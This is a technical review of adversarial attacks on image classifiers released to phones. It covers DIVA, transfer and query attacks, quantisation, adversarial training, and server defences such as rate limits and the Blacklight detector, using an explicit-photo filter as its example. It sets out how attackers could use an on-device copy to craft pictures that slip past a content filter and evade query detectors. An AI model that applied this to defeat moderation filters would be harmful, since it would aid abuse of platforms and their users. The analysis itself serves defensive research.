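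The third row of the table matters most for a phone app, since outsiders don't have the server model. The attacker builds a full-precision network with the compressed model's architecture and trains it to imitate the compressed model's outputs. They then run DIVA with this network in place of the original. Hao and colleagues trained theirs on 12,811 pictures.

Their set-up favoured the attacker, though. The rebuilt network started, where possible, from the same public ImageNet weights as the original model, and the 12,811 pictures came from the public ImageNet training set. If a provider trains a filter from scratch on private photos, an attacker would have to start from the compressed model's own parameters and find suitable pictures, and might do worse.

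The PGD row seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' finding that pictures crafted on an 8-bit ImageNet model work as well against the server model as pictures crafted on the server model itself. In Hao and colleagues' tests, many pictures crafted on the 8-bit model fooled only that model. The results probably differ because Hong and colleagues rounded a finished network, while Hao and colleagues retrained theirs for two epochs to suit the lower precision. On 6–8% of ordinary test pictures, either the original or the retrained network was right but not both, although average accuracy fell by only about two points. Retraining may therefore make a released model less useful for attacking the server model, while giving DIVA more differences to exploit.

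### Why checking on the server would miss it

Providers have a practical reason to test only the original model. Hao and colleagues cite a Facebook estimate that its models ran on more than 2,000 kinds of phone chip, so an operator might need thousands of compressed versions. Engineers typically validate and debug with the original because it has almost the same average accuracy as the compressed versions.

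Suppose someone receives an explicit picture that the phone's filter should have caught, and reports it. The provider runs the picture through the server model, which correctly refuses it. The engineers might conclude that the app is out of date or has a bug, and stop looking for an attack. Training the server model on the reported picture wouldn't obviously help, since that model already refuses it.

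The provider could instead keep a copy of every released version and compare that copy's answer with the server model's. Flagging every disagreement would raise many false alarms, because the models also disagree on some unaltered pictures. The difference in confidence might be more useful. On unaltered pictures, the two models' confidence in the correct label differed by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with 57–72 points after DIVA. But an attacker who knew about the check could aim for a smaller difference. The check also requires sending the picture to the provider, and many apps run their models on the phone to avoid uploading private photos.

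Comparing versions would also help against other problems. Huang and colleagues' survey describes a backdoor that stays dormant at full precision and becomes active when a developer converts the model to 8 bits, so testing the full-precision model would not reveal it.

### Does compression itself protect a model?

Some studies find that storing a model at lower precision makes it more robust, and others find the opposite. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the conflict to differences in how the studies trained and quantised their models. It compares these choices on one small network, a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10.

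How much lower precision helps depends heavily on the strength of the attack. With ordinary training and an attack budget of 8/255, the network got almost nothing right under attack at any precision. With a budget of only 1/255, reducing its activations (the intermediate values) to 2 bits raised accuracy under attack by 33 percentage points, while reducing its weights to 2 bits raised it by only 7.

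Rounding can absorb small changes and magnify larger ones. Two bits allow only four levels, say 0, 1, 2 and 3. If an attack moves an intermediate value from 1.1 to 1.3, both round to 1 and the change disappears. Moving it from 1.4 to 1.6 changes the rounded value from 1 to 2, so a change of 0.2 becomes a change of 1. This may explain why, in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), 2-bit and 4-bit models were more accurate than full-precision ones under weak attacks but lost accuracy faster as the attacks grew stronger. Low precision gave no significant protection against adversarial patches, which heavily change one region of the picture. Patches made on a 32-bit model transferred well to 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit versions.

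Eight bits, the usual precision on phones, allow 256 levels and so absorb much less. PGD had a success rate of over 98% on Hao and colleagues' 8-bit networks at 8/255, so they offer little protection at that setting. It also fooled their pruned networks, which were a third of the original size, on 100% of pictures, and networks that were both pruned and quantised on 98.4–99.7%.

Some of the robustness that studies report at low precision may be an illusion caused by gradient masking. A rounding function is flat except where it jumps between levels, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who computes the gradient directly may find no direction to follow, even though a successful change to the input exists. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that attackers can get around this by crafting the input on a full-precision surrogate or by using a query attack. According to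 Li, Meng and colleagues, binarised networks, which use one bit per value, looked robust in 2017, but later work traced the effect to obscured gradients.

Masking could also partly explain why rounding activations had a larger effect than rounding weights in the 2024 tests. A network with rounded weights still responds smoothly to its input, while one with rounded activations responds in steps. But rounded activations also absorb small changes, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures alone whether the effect is real protection or masking.

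An evaluator can check for masked gradients by comparing examples crafted on the full-precision model with examples crafted directly on the quantised one. If the transferred examples do more damage, masking probably weakened the direct attack. *AERIAL* (2026) ran this check on 8-bit networks that interpret brain-wave recordings (EEG) and found no sign of masking. One network's accuracy was 22.5–22.6% under direct attack, depending on the quantisation method, and 22.7–22.8% under examples transferred from full precision. The gradients of the full-precision network and a retrained 8-bit version had a cosine similarity of 0.998, so retraining for low precision doesn't always separate a model from its original as much as it did in the DIVA experiments.

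### When the released model inherits robustness

Compression can preserve robustness that the provider built into the server model through adversarial training. Li, Meng and colleagues measured this with PGD at 8/255. For the two retrained models, the full-precision column shows results after the same extra training but without rounding.

| Original model and method | Ordinary accuracy, 8 bits | Under attack, full precision | Under attack, 8 bits | Under attack, 4 bits |
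|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, rounded | 92.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained model, rounded | 77.0% | 46.4% | 46.6% | 47.8% |
| Adversarially trained model, retrained on ordinary pictures | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarially trained model, retrained on adversarial examples | 77.4% | 46.3% | 47.4% | 48.5% |

Rounding alone kept all the robustness, even at 4 bits. (The paper's text describes a decline at lower precision, but its figures rise slightly.) Retraining on ordinary pictures removed the robustness with or without rounding, so the retraining caused the loss.

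A quantised model may still inherit only modest robustness on harder tasks. Hao and colleagues quantised an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet50 and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. With c = 5, DIVA's success rate fell to about 13%, but the quantised model classified only about 22% of pictures correctly under either DIVA or PGD. DIVA failed mostly because the altered pictures also fooled the original model.

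A provider could easily lose inherited robustness without noticing. In the CIFAR-10 tests, retraining on ordinary pictures raised the 8-bit model's accuracy on such pictures from 77.0% to 90.5%, so anyone who checked only that number would have thought the model had improved.

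## Does making the server model robust stop both attacks?

A provider can train the server model to withstand small changes to its inputs. This weakens both transfer and query attacks, but an attacker still gains a lot from a released model that shares the server's robustness. Hong and colleagues tested this in December 2022 and concluded that a robust server reduces the threat from query attacks but not from transfer attacks. Their figures don't really support that contrast, because they scored the two attacks on different scales.

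### How adversarial training works, and what it costs

The standard way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst version of each picture within the perturbation budget:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ℒ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

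At each training step, the provider runs PGD against the current model to approximate the inner maximum, then adjusts the parameters so that the model classifies the altered pictures correctly. The pictures that fool the model change as it learns, so the provider has to make new ones at each step. For the photo filter, the provider would attack the partly trained filter with altered explicit pictures and correct it whenever it let one through.

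Hong and colleagues used seven PGD steps per picture, with a budget of 8/255. Each step needs its own gradient computation, so this training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. *Defense That Attacks* uses free adversarial training, a variant that needs less computation. It repeats each batch four times and uses every gradient computation to update both the perturbations and the parameters.

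Making a model robust also tends to make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. Hong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ResNet50 fell from 91.0% to 80.2%, so it made more than twice as many mistakes for users who weren't attacking it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports smaller gaps between ordinary models and robust ones from *RobustBench*, a public benchmark for robust image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, 66 robust models averaged 87.7% and 12 ordinary models 94.0%. On ImageNet, 17 robust models averaged 71.7% and 68 ordinary ones 75.8%. The two groups contain different architectures, so these gaps aren't due purely to robustness.

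Hong and colleagues' security game fixes how the provider trains the server model, so the provider can't trade accuracy for robustness. They therefore treat the robust server as a "strawman solution". A company that would lose a lot if its filter were fooled might accept the lower accuracy.

Robust training protects the model against changes near the size used in training, but the protection fades quickly as the changes get larger. *Defense That Attacks* trained an ImageNet ResNet50 with a perturbation limit of 2/255. The model classified 60.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 31.5% after a PGD attack with the same limit, 13.2% at 4/255 and 8.2% at 5/255.

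### Attacks on a robust server

Hong and colleagues built released models from the robust ResNet50 and repeated their attacks. They also used adversarial training for the three compact architectures they trained from scratch (NASNet, MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet). The newly trained ResNet50 has the same accuracy as the server model, so it was presumably adversarially trained too. The last column is a calculation explained below.

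| Attacker's surrogate | Accuracy of surrogate | FGSM, RFR | PGD-10, RFR | FR | Average queries | Share of failures × 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 23% | 3,106 | 3,080 |
| Newly trained ResNet50 | 80.2% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 49% | 2,075 | 2,040 |
| The server model itself | 80.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 64% | 1,476 | 1,440 |
| Quantised to 8 bits | 80.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 64% | 1,475 | 1,440 |
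| Pruned | 76.8% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 53% | 1,886 | 1,880 |
| ResNet18, distilled | 87.7% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25% | 3,046 | 3,000 |
| NASNet, distilled | 81.0% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 26% | 3,011 | 2,960 |
| NASNet, from scratch | 75.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 43% | 2,302 | 2,280 |
| MobileNetV2, from scratch | 80.8% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 47% | 2,125 | 2,120 |
| SqueezeNet, from scratch | 78.2% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 48% | 2,109 | 2,080 |

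With the 8-bit model as the surrogate, the relative fooling rate stayed at 1.00 for both transfer attacks. P-RGF's fooling rate fell from 100% on the ordinary server to 64% on the robust one, and the average number of queries rose from 14 to 1,475. Hong and colleagues inferred that robust training of the server reduces the extra vulnerability to query attacks but not to transfer attacks. They cautioned that the query attack may be too weak to test a robust model properly.

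### Why the two scores can't be compared

RFR is the accuracy the server loses to transferred pictures divided by the accuracy it loses to a white-box attack. If the surrogate is identical to the server, the two losses are equal and the RFR is 1.00, however robust the server is. The 8-bit model is nearly identical to the server, so we can tell from its RFR that it is a faithful copy, but not whether robust training helped. FR isn't divided by the white-box loss, so it falls when the server becomes harder to fool, whatever surrogate the attacker has.

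Suppose a white-box PGD attack lowers the robust server's accuracy by 35 points. (This figure is an assumption, because Hong and colleagues don't report the real one.) An RFR of 1.00 then means that transferred pictures also lower its accuracy by 35 points. That is less than half the loss of about 91 points that the same RFR meant on the ordinary server.

The assumption is roughly in line with other evidence. The adversarially trained ResNet20 that Li, Meng and colleagues attacked at the same budget lost about 30 points of accuracy. The P-RGF results suggest a somewhat larger loss. The server misclassified 64% of pictures when P-RGF used the server itself as the surrogate. It gets 19.8% of ordinary pictures wrong, so the attack must have caused errors on at least 44%. PGD-10 may well cause a smaller loss, because P-RGF can take many more steps. Even a loss of 44 points would be less than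 half the loss on the ordinary server.

The two attacks look similarly effective against the robust server when measured on the same scale. If PGD images crafted on the 8-bit copy lower the server's accuracy by 35 points, it would be wrong on about 55% of inputs, compared with 64% under P-RGF. The ordinary server was wrong on about 100% of inputs under both attacks.

The similarity makes sense because P-RGF is nearly a transfer attack when its surrogate is a near-copy of the target. P-RGF fails on 36% of pictures, probably because following the gradient doesn't lead to a mistake within the budget. A transfer attack from the same copy would usually fail on those pictures for the same reason.

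Hong and colleagues write that the RFR for the compact models NASNet, MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet rose from 0.1–0.2 on the ordinary server to 0.5–0.6 on the robust one, but that is true only of FGSM. Under PGD, MobileNetV2's RFR fell from 0.72 to 0.61, while NASNet's rose from 0.46 to 0.52 and SqueezeNet's from 0.45 to 0.62. With the same assumed 35 points, MobileNetV2's accuracy loss under PGD drops from about 66 points to 21. The change under FGSM is less clear, because an RFR of 0.21 on the ordinary server meant a loss of about 13 points, while 0.61 on the robust server could mean any loss up to 21. An attacker would choose PGD against the ordinary server, so the fall from 66 to 21 better measures what robust training achieved.

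FGSM and PGD have almost the same RFR in every row of the table, unlike on the ordinary server. This is plausibly because adversarial training makes the loss close to linear within the budget. The gradient at the original picture would then remain useful throughout the budget, so taking more steps wouldn't improve transfer much.

### What the query counts mean

Attacking the robust server probably doesn't take about a hundred times as much work as attacking the ordinary one, even though the average is 1,475 queries. As on the ordinary server, the average appears to count each failure as 4,000 queries. Failures on 36% of pictures would then contribute 0.36 × 4,000 = 1,440 queries to the average, leaving 35 for the successes. Dividing 35 by the 64% of attempts that succeeded gives roughly 50 queries per success.

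This is an inference from the published averages, but the rest of the table fits it. In all ten rows, the failures alone account for the reported average to within about 50 queries. The figure of 50 queries per success is rough and could be from about 25 to 85, because Hong and colleagues round the fooling rate to a whole percentage. Some successes may also have needed no queries, if the attack started from pictures that the server already misclassified.

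So robust training seems to have divided the pictures into those the attacker can still alter quickly to fool the model and those that can't be made to fool it within 4,000 queries. It did much less to slow down the successful attacks. A photo host therefore can't rely on a robust filter to make attackers expose themselves through thousands of uploads.

The fooling rates may include the server's ordinary mistakes, since Hong and colleagues chose their 1,000 pictures at random and don't mention removing those that the server already misclassified. If so, the attacker with no surrogate achieved almost nothing, because the 23% fooling rate is only about three points above the robust server's natural error rate of 19.8%. The caveat about weak attacks matters most here, since an attacker using random search might have done considerably better than 23%.

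Even so, the release clearly helps the attacker. The 8-bit copy raises the fooling rate on the robust server from 23% to 64%, and ordinary mistakes can't explain the difference because they add equally to both figures. The vulnerability increase, as defined in the security game, is 41 percentage points, down from 72 on the ordinary server. An attacker who can adversarially train their own ResNet50 already reaches 49% without the copy, so the copy adds only 15 points, compared with 18 on the ordinary server. Robust training greatly lowers this attacker's success rate but hardly changes how much the release helps them.

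RobNet, an architecture that an automated search selected for robustness, gave similar results. Hong and colleagues adversarially trained it to 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The RFR was 1.00 with an 8-bit copy and about 0.85 with a pruned one. With these copies, P-RGF succeeded on 45–55% of pictures, using 1,547–2,186 queries on average, and they report that this was twice its success rate without a surrogate. The lower end of the query range doesn't fit the calculation above. If every failure counted as 4,000 queries, an average of 1,547 would require success on at least 61% of pictures. One of the published ranges may be approximate.

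For both RobNet and ResNet50, a robust server is harder to fool than an ordinary one, and releasing a copy makes the server easier to fool. Hong and colleagues describe the RobNet result as an increase in vulnerability but the ResNet50 result as a reduction.

### Released models that don't inherit the robustness

The distilled models are the clearest exception to the claim that robust training doesn't affect transfer attacks. The distilled ResNet18's PGD score fell from 0.70 to 0.05, and the distilled NASNet's fell from 0.40 to 0.10. P-RGF did only two or three points better with either model as its surrogate than with no surrogate.

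These students probably didn't inherit the teacher's robustness. The ResNet18 scores 87.7% on ordinary pictures, well above its teacher's 80.2%. In this it resembles the robust model that lost its robustness when Li, Meng and colleagues retrained it on ordinary pictures. If the student behaves like an ordinary model, its gradients may follow fine patterns that the robust server was trained not to rely on, so changing a picture based on those gradients would have little effect on the server.

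Neither quantising the robust server model nor distilling it on ordinary pictures protects both the server and the phones. Quantising it gives phone users a filter that keeps the server's robustness, but also gives attackers an excellent surrogate. Distilling it gives attackers a poor surrogate, but the filter on the phone is then probably as easy to fool as any undefended model, and the phone's owner has its exact gradients.

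The distilled model's protection of the server may also depend on attackers using the model unmodified. An attacker could adversarially train it, or train a new model if they have suitable images. The newly trained robust ResNet50 reached a PGD score of 0.65 without using any released model. Nobody seems to have tested an attack that starts by adversarially training the distilled model.

### A robust released model and an ordinary server

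The provider could instead keep an accurate ordinary model on the server and adversarially train only the released model. Hong and colleagues tried this with an undefended ResNet50 on the server, which had 92% accuracy.

| Robust released model | Accuracy | FGSM, RFR | PGD-10, RFR | Average queries | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83% | 0.03 | 0.27 | 2,285 | 47% |
| ResNet18 | 78% | 0.04 | 0.30 | 2,248 | 47% |
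| NASNet | 75% | 0.05 | 0.42 | 1,787 | 59% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82% | 0.03 | 0.22 | 2,430 | 44% |
| SqueezeNet | 81% | 0.03 | 0.25 | 2,273 | 47% |

These models were poor surrogates for an ordinary server but better than none, since P-RGF without a surrogate fooled a comparable server on 28% of pictures. An attacker who could train an ordinary ResNet50 would reach 82%, so they would have no reason to use the released model. Hong and colleagues also tried an adversarially robust form of distillation, which produced a ResNet18 with 72% accuracy, a PGD score of 0.26 and a fooling rate of 44%.

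Under this arrangement, phone users would get a filter that is 10 to 18 points less accurate than an undefended one but harder to fool directly. The comparison with the server alone leaves out that benefit.

The results of Fenaux and colleagues suggest a way round it. One of the nine attacks they tested, LGV, trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before making the attack pictures. Starting from a moderately robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV raised the error rate of ordinary targets by 86 percentage points, while no other attack raised it by more than 24. Fenaux and colleagues think the extra training undoes the surrogate's robustness. A phone owner might do the same to a robust released model if they have enough suitable training pictures. Those would be harder to get for a filter trained on private photos than for a CIFAR-10 model, whose training set is public.

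### Are robust models better surrogates?

Hong and colleagues' results cover all four combinations of robust and ordinary models. The third column below converts RFR into lost accuracy, again assuming that a white-box attack lowers the robust server's accuracy by 35 points.

| Server and surrogate | PGD-10, RFR | Server accuracy lost | FR (with no surrogate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server, new ordinary ResNet50 | 0.66 | about 60 points | 82% (28%) |
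| Ordinary server, robust ResNet50 | 0.27 | about 25 points | 47% (28%) |
| Robust server, new robust ResNet50 | 0.65 | about 23 points | 49% (23%) |
| Robust server, distilled ResNet18 (probably ordinary) | 0.05 | about 2 points | 25% (23%) |

In these experiments, the attacker does best when the surrogate and the server model are both robust or both ordinary. Two papers from late 2025 tested this on many more models, and their results agree for robust targets but not for ordinary ones.

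Fenaux and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks on 181 models, using budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They ranked the robust models by accuracy under a strong white-box attack and used the worst, median and best as surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* took ready-made ordinary versions of 36 ImageNet architectures and adversarially trained a second version of each, then used eight of these models to attack sixteen others. It used only one attack, MIG, with a budget of 16/255. MIG averages gradients along a path from a black image to the input image and adds momentum.

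| Surrogate and target | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10: errors added | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet: errors added | *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet: accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate, ordinary target | 71.4 points | 33.2 points | 32.9% |
| Robust surrogate, ordinary target | 20.9 points | 8.2 points | 26.6% |
| Ordinary surrogate, robust target | 2.5 points | 1.7 points | 48.1% |
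| Robust surrogate, robust target | 9.0 points | 4.2 points | 13.2% |

(The figures for Fenaux and colleagues are averages over the nine attacks, and those in the rows with a robust surrogate use the median one.)

Both papers find that robust surrogates work better against robust targets. For ordinary targets, Fenaux and colleagues, like Hong and colleagues, find that an ordinary surrogate works much better, while *Defense That Attacks* finds that a robust one works somewhat better.

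The budgets probably explain much of the disagreement. *Defense That Attacks* trained its robust models to resist changes of only 2/255, then attacked with changes eight times as large. Its surrogates were therefore only mildly robust, and perhaps still shared many patterns with ordinary models. The attack was also strong enough to alter the visible content of a picture. Maps of which parts of an ostrich photo mattered to DenseNet121 showed that the robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Large changes to the bird's body would plausibly confuse any classifier, robust or not.

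Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, give a further reason to distrust results at 16/255. They argue that an untargeted attack of that size may succeed by degrading the picture in general, without exploiting any weakness that the two models share. They recommend using a budget of 4/255 for the main test and counting only pictures that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack.

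Fenaux and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that mildly robust surrogates are especially good. Against ordinary targets, the least robust of their three surrogates did worst on average on both datasets. But these surrogates came from a benchmark that tests at larger budgets, so they may not resemble models trained at 2/255. Rerunning the surrogates from *Defense That Attacks* at 4/255 would help settle the question, and would take little work because the researchers have released them.

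Wang, Zheng and colleagues agree with the other two papers about robust targets, and add that architecture matters less than people often assume. They found that attacks could transfer poorly between an ordinary and a robust model with the same architecture, and better between robust models with different architectures. Hong and colleagues' table is consistent with this. An adversarially trained SqueezeNet was nearly as good a surrogate as a new ResNet50 against the robust ResNet50, but clearly worse against the ordinary server.

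The same paper divides the transferred attack's success rate by that of a white-box attack on the target. This ratio closely resembles RFR, and the two are identical if the test includes only pictures that the target originally classified correctly. But Wang, Zheng and colleagues also report the transferred attack's success rate on its own, so a reader can see whether a high ratio corresponds to a lot of damage or only a little.

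### How much damage transfer does to robust targets

By this measure, robust training reduces the transfer threat, at least when the surrogate isn't a copy of the target. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, the best combinations of attack and surrogate raised the error rate of robust models by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet, compared with 92 and 47 for ordinary models. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, 2024) tested 13 transfer and query attacks against eight ImageNet defences and likewise found that the most advanced attacks struggled even against simple adversarially trained models.

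But earlier tests may have made robust models look safer than they are because, as Fenaux and colleagues point out, benchmarks normally craft attacks only on ordinary surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an ordinary surrogate added 4.6 points to the robust models' error rate, and switching to a robust surrogate made this increase almost four times as large. The surrogate didn't have to be very robust. When they used each of ten robust models of varying strength to attack the others, a surrogate's robustness had no consistent relation to how well its attacks transferred.

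Other benchmark figures may be too high. Wang, Ge and colleagues report that attacks crafted on four ordinary networks at once fooled an adversarially trained model 42–44% of the time, with a budget of 16/255. But the rate barely depended on the attack method. One method was far weaker than another on most ordinary networks. It fooled the vision transformer ViT 18% of the time, compared with 32% for the stronger method, but it fooled the robust model 42% of the time, compared with 43%. The robust model would probably have made most of those errors anyway, or in response to any change of that size.

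All of these surrogates were trained separately from their targets. A released copy of a robust server should be more dangerous, because it matches the server in everything, including robustness. Without a released copy, outsiders usually have to guess whether the server is robust, and they would have trouble training a robust surrogate for a filter whose training pictures they can't get.

Fenaux and colleagues estimate what keeping that fact secret is worth, by treating the choice as a game. For VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks, their ImageNet results give the attacker these error rates:

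| | Ordinary target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Robust surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the provider announces that its model is robust, the attacker picks a robust surrogate and succeeds 36.4% of the time. If the provider says nothing and randomly uses an ordinary model 21.5% of the time, the attacker can't do better than 36.1% on average. Across all the attacks and both datasets, secrecy lowered the attacker's success rate by at most about one percentage point. So a provider loses little if a release reveals that its server model is robust. It loses much more if the release gives the attacker a matching surrogate, which raised the success rate from 23% to 64%.

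### What the best robust models offer

RobustBench measures robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still classifies correctly under AutoAttack. This is an approximate lower bound on the model's accuracy under transfer or query attacks, because neither can fool the model on a picture that has no adversarial example within the budget. The bound is approximate because AutoAttack may miss some adversarial examples.

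In October 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench's leaderboard had 91.1% ordinary accuracy and 65.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its ordinary accuracy matched that of Hong and colleagues' undefended ResNet50, so a provider needn't always accept a fall to 80%. But it was a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16, and an undefended model of that size would presumably be more accurate. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an independent tracker, lists a 2023 model with 71.1% robust accuracy. It includes only three results, so the current record may be higher.

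The robust server's accuracy under attack is 71.1%, so an attacker could still fool it on about 29% of pictures, including those it gets wrong without any attack. The ordinary server could be fooled on 100%. The 29% limit applies even if the attacker has an exact copy of the robust model, and it is a real obstacle for someone who needs to get one particular picture past the filter.

A robust server is less of an obstacle for someone who has many forbidden pictures and doesn't mind which of them get through. With an 8-bit copy of the server on their phone, they can attack every picture offline and upload only the ones that fool the copy. Most of these would probably fool the server too, because the copy behaves almost exactly like it. RFR and FR both rely on the average success rate over all pictures, which would then greatly understate how often the attacker's uploads succeed.

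## Which other server defences work against which attack?

A provider can also leave the server model unchanged and limit what people can learn by sending it pictures. These defences can make a query attack slow, expensive or easy to notice. They can do little against a transfer attack, because the attacker uploads the finished picture only once.

### Rate limits and account bans

A rate limit caps how many pictures an account can submit in a given time. Fenaux and colleagues regard it as the main defence against query attacks.

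A query limit works better against attacks that need more queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that in 2019 Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute and charged $1.50 per thousand. At that rate and price, the 4,000 queries that Hong and colleagues allowed per picture would take just over two minutes and cost $6.

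A photo host can set a much lower limit, say 100 uploads a day. An attacker who needs 600 queries to get one picture through would take six days. In the December 2022 experiments, an attacker with an 8-bit copy of the server model needed about 14 queries on average, which would get about seven pictures through every day under this limit.

To stop that attacker, the host would have to react within about a dozen uploads. Limiting all uploads to that number would make the service useless to honest users, so counting refusals makes more sense. Every failed trial against the photo filter is a refusal, and a ban after ten of them would interrupt many guided attacks. It would also ban some honest users. If the filter wrongly refuses one ordinary picture in 200, someone who uploads 2,000 holiday photos can expect ten refusals.

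A ban hinders an attacker only as much as having to open a new account does, so it has little effect if accounts are free. Chen and colleagues assume that opening an account requires something like a valid credit card or phone number.

### Detecting series of similar pictures

Most trial pictures in a query attack are slightly altered versions of earlier ones, and a provider can look for that pattern. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists three things a detector for this pattern typically needs besides the classifier: a way to reduce each picture to a few features, a store of past queries, and a threshold for how close a new query can be to a stored one.

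Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a separate query history for each account. A small neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar numbers to a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies, and clearly different numbers to different pictures. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar queries in that account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider closes the account. The researchers chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures if they arrived in random order.

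The detector was tested against two label-only attacks. Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average to produce one adversarial example and triggered 288 detections. NES, which estimates gradients from random nearby points, took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries. This is the detector's maximum rate, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its history after each detection. An attacker would still need hundreds of accounts to produce one adversarial example.

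The 14-query attack would escape this detector, since the attacker finishes before the 51st query. The provider could compare each picture with fewer neighbours, but would then need a much stricter threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%. A stricter threshold might still catch P-RGF, whose trial pictures are nearly identical, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compare each query with those from every account, and reject suspicious queries instead of banning anyone. Blacklight works in three steps:

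1. It rounds the pixel values to multiples of a coarse step (50 on the usual scale), which removes many tiny changes.
2. It slides a window of 20 values along the picture and computes a hash at each position. A hash is a scrambled number that changes completely if any value in the window changes. A CIFAR-10 picture gives 3,053 hashes, and Blacklight keeps the 50 that rank highest as the picture's fingerprint. The calculation includes a secret random value, so outsiders can't compute fingerprints themselves.
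3. It compares the fingerprint with all the stored ones. If any of them shares more than 25 hashes with it, Blacklight rejects the picture.

The table shows results for targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 model. The third column gives the number of queries each attack needed without the defence.

| Attack | Server returns | Median queries to succeed | Average queries before detection | Share of queries detected |
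|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | Scores | 760 | 2 | 99.6% |
| NES | Scores | 1,961 | 2 | 98.4% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 957 | 6 | 96.4% |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 2,076 | 28 | 68.8% |
| NES | Label | 6,447 | 2 | 98.4% |

When Blacklight rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Li and colleagues also tested the earlier detector, which flagged fewer than 2% of the queries. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78–100% of the time. The two groups make different assumptions about what an account costs. If each account costs the attacker real money, 288 bans for one picture may be enough of a deterrent.

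Blacklight would probably detect an attack of 14 queries. Li and colleagues simulated very short attacks by keeping ten evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight detected 91–100% of the shortened ECO, HopSkipJump and score-based NES attacks, but only 48% of the Boundary attacks and 31% of the label-only NES attacks. They also simulated an attacker who knows the exact gradient and submits every step of a white-box attack as a query. With PGD, this attacker needed 3.1 queries on average, and Blacklight detected 81% of the attempts. An attacker with a near-copy of the server model has almost the same advantage, although P-RGF also sends many tiny variations of one picture, which should make it easier to detect.

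Detecting the attack may not stop it. If the server rejects the trial pictures, the attacker can run the same steps on the released copy and upload only the result. Both groups state that their detectors can't stop transferred pictures. Detection therefore matters most when the released model is a mediocre surrogate and the attacker needs the server's answers to correct the picture. For example, with a MobileNetV2 trained from scratch, P-RGF averaged 656 queries on CIFAR-10, which gives a detector far more queries to examine.

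Detectors can also hinder people who query a server to train their own surrogate, since some of these model-stealing attacks send series of similar pictures. Releasing a model to devices gives attackers a surrogate without these queries.

Attackers can weaken a detector by adapting to it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that some label-only attacks can bypass the detector Blacklight.

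The same paper describes boundary detection, which flags accounts that send many pictures for which the model gives two classes almost equal probability. Label-only attacks make many of their queries in this region. But an attacker whose pictures reach it is already close to success, and a transferred picture that uses the whole perturbation budget may land well beyond it.

False alarms are likely to be more common in practice than in these tests. Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1%, but the test pictures were mostly unrelated. Real users upload several shots of the same scene, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* warns that a detector could mistake a series of CCTV stills for an attack. Because Blacklight compares pictures across accounts, it might also reject a popular picture that thousands of people repost, unless the host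 makes an exception for exact copies. False alarms do less harm if the host only rejects the upload instead of closing the account.

Detectors also have nothing to find when an attacker doesn't care which picture gets through. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier with 92% accuracy misclassifies about one in 13 ordinary pictures. An attacker with a large collection can upload unrelated pictures until one gets through.

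### Returning a label without scores

Hiding the scores removes the information that P-RGF and Square Attack rely on. In the Blacklight tests on CIFAR-10, NES needed about three times as many queries with labels alone as with scores. But attackers can choose whichever attack suits the server. On CIFAR-10, the fastest score-based attack (ECO) took 760 queries and the fastest label-only attack (HopSkipJump) took 957. On ImageNet, they took 3,066 and 12,625. The comparison is rough because ECO limits the largest change to any pixel value, while HopSkipJump limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

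Honest users of the photo host lose nothing if it withholds the scores, since they only need to know whether their upload went through. Customers of an image-recognition service might need the scores, for instance to decide which pictures a person should check.

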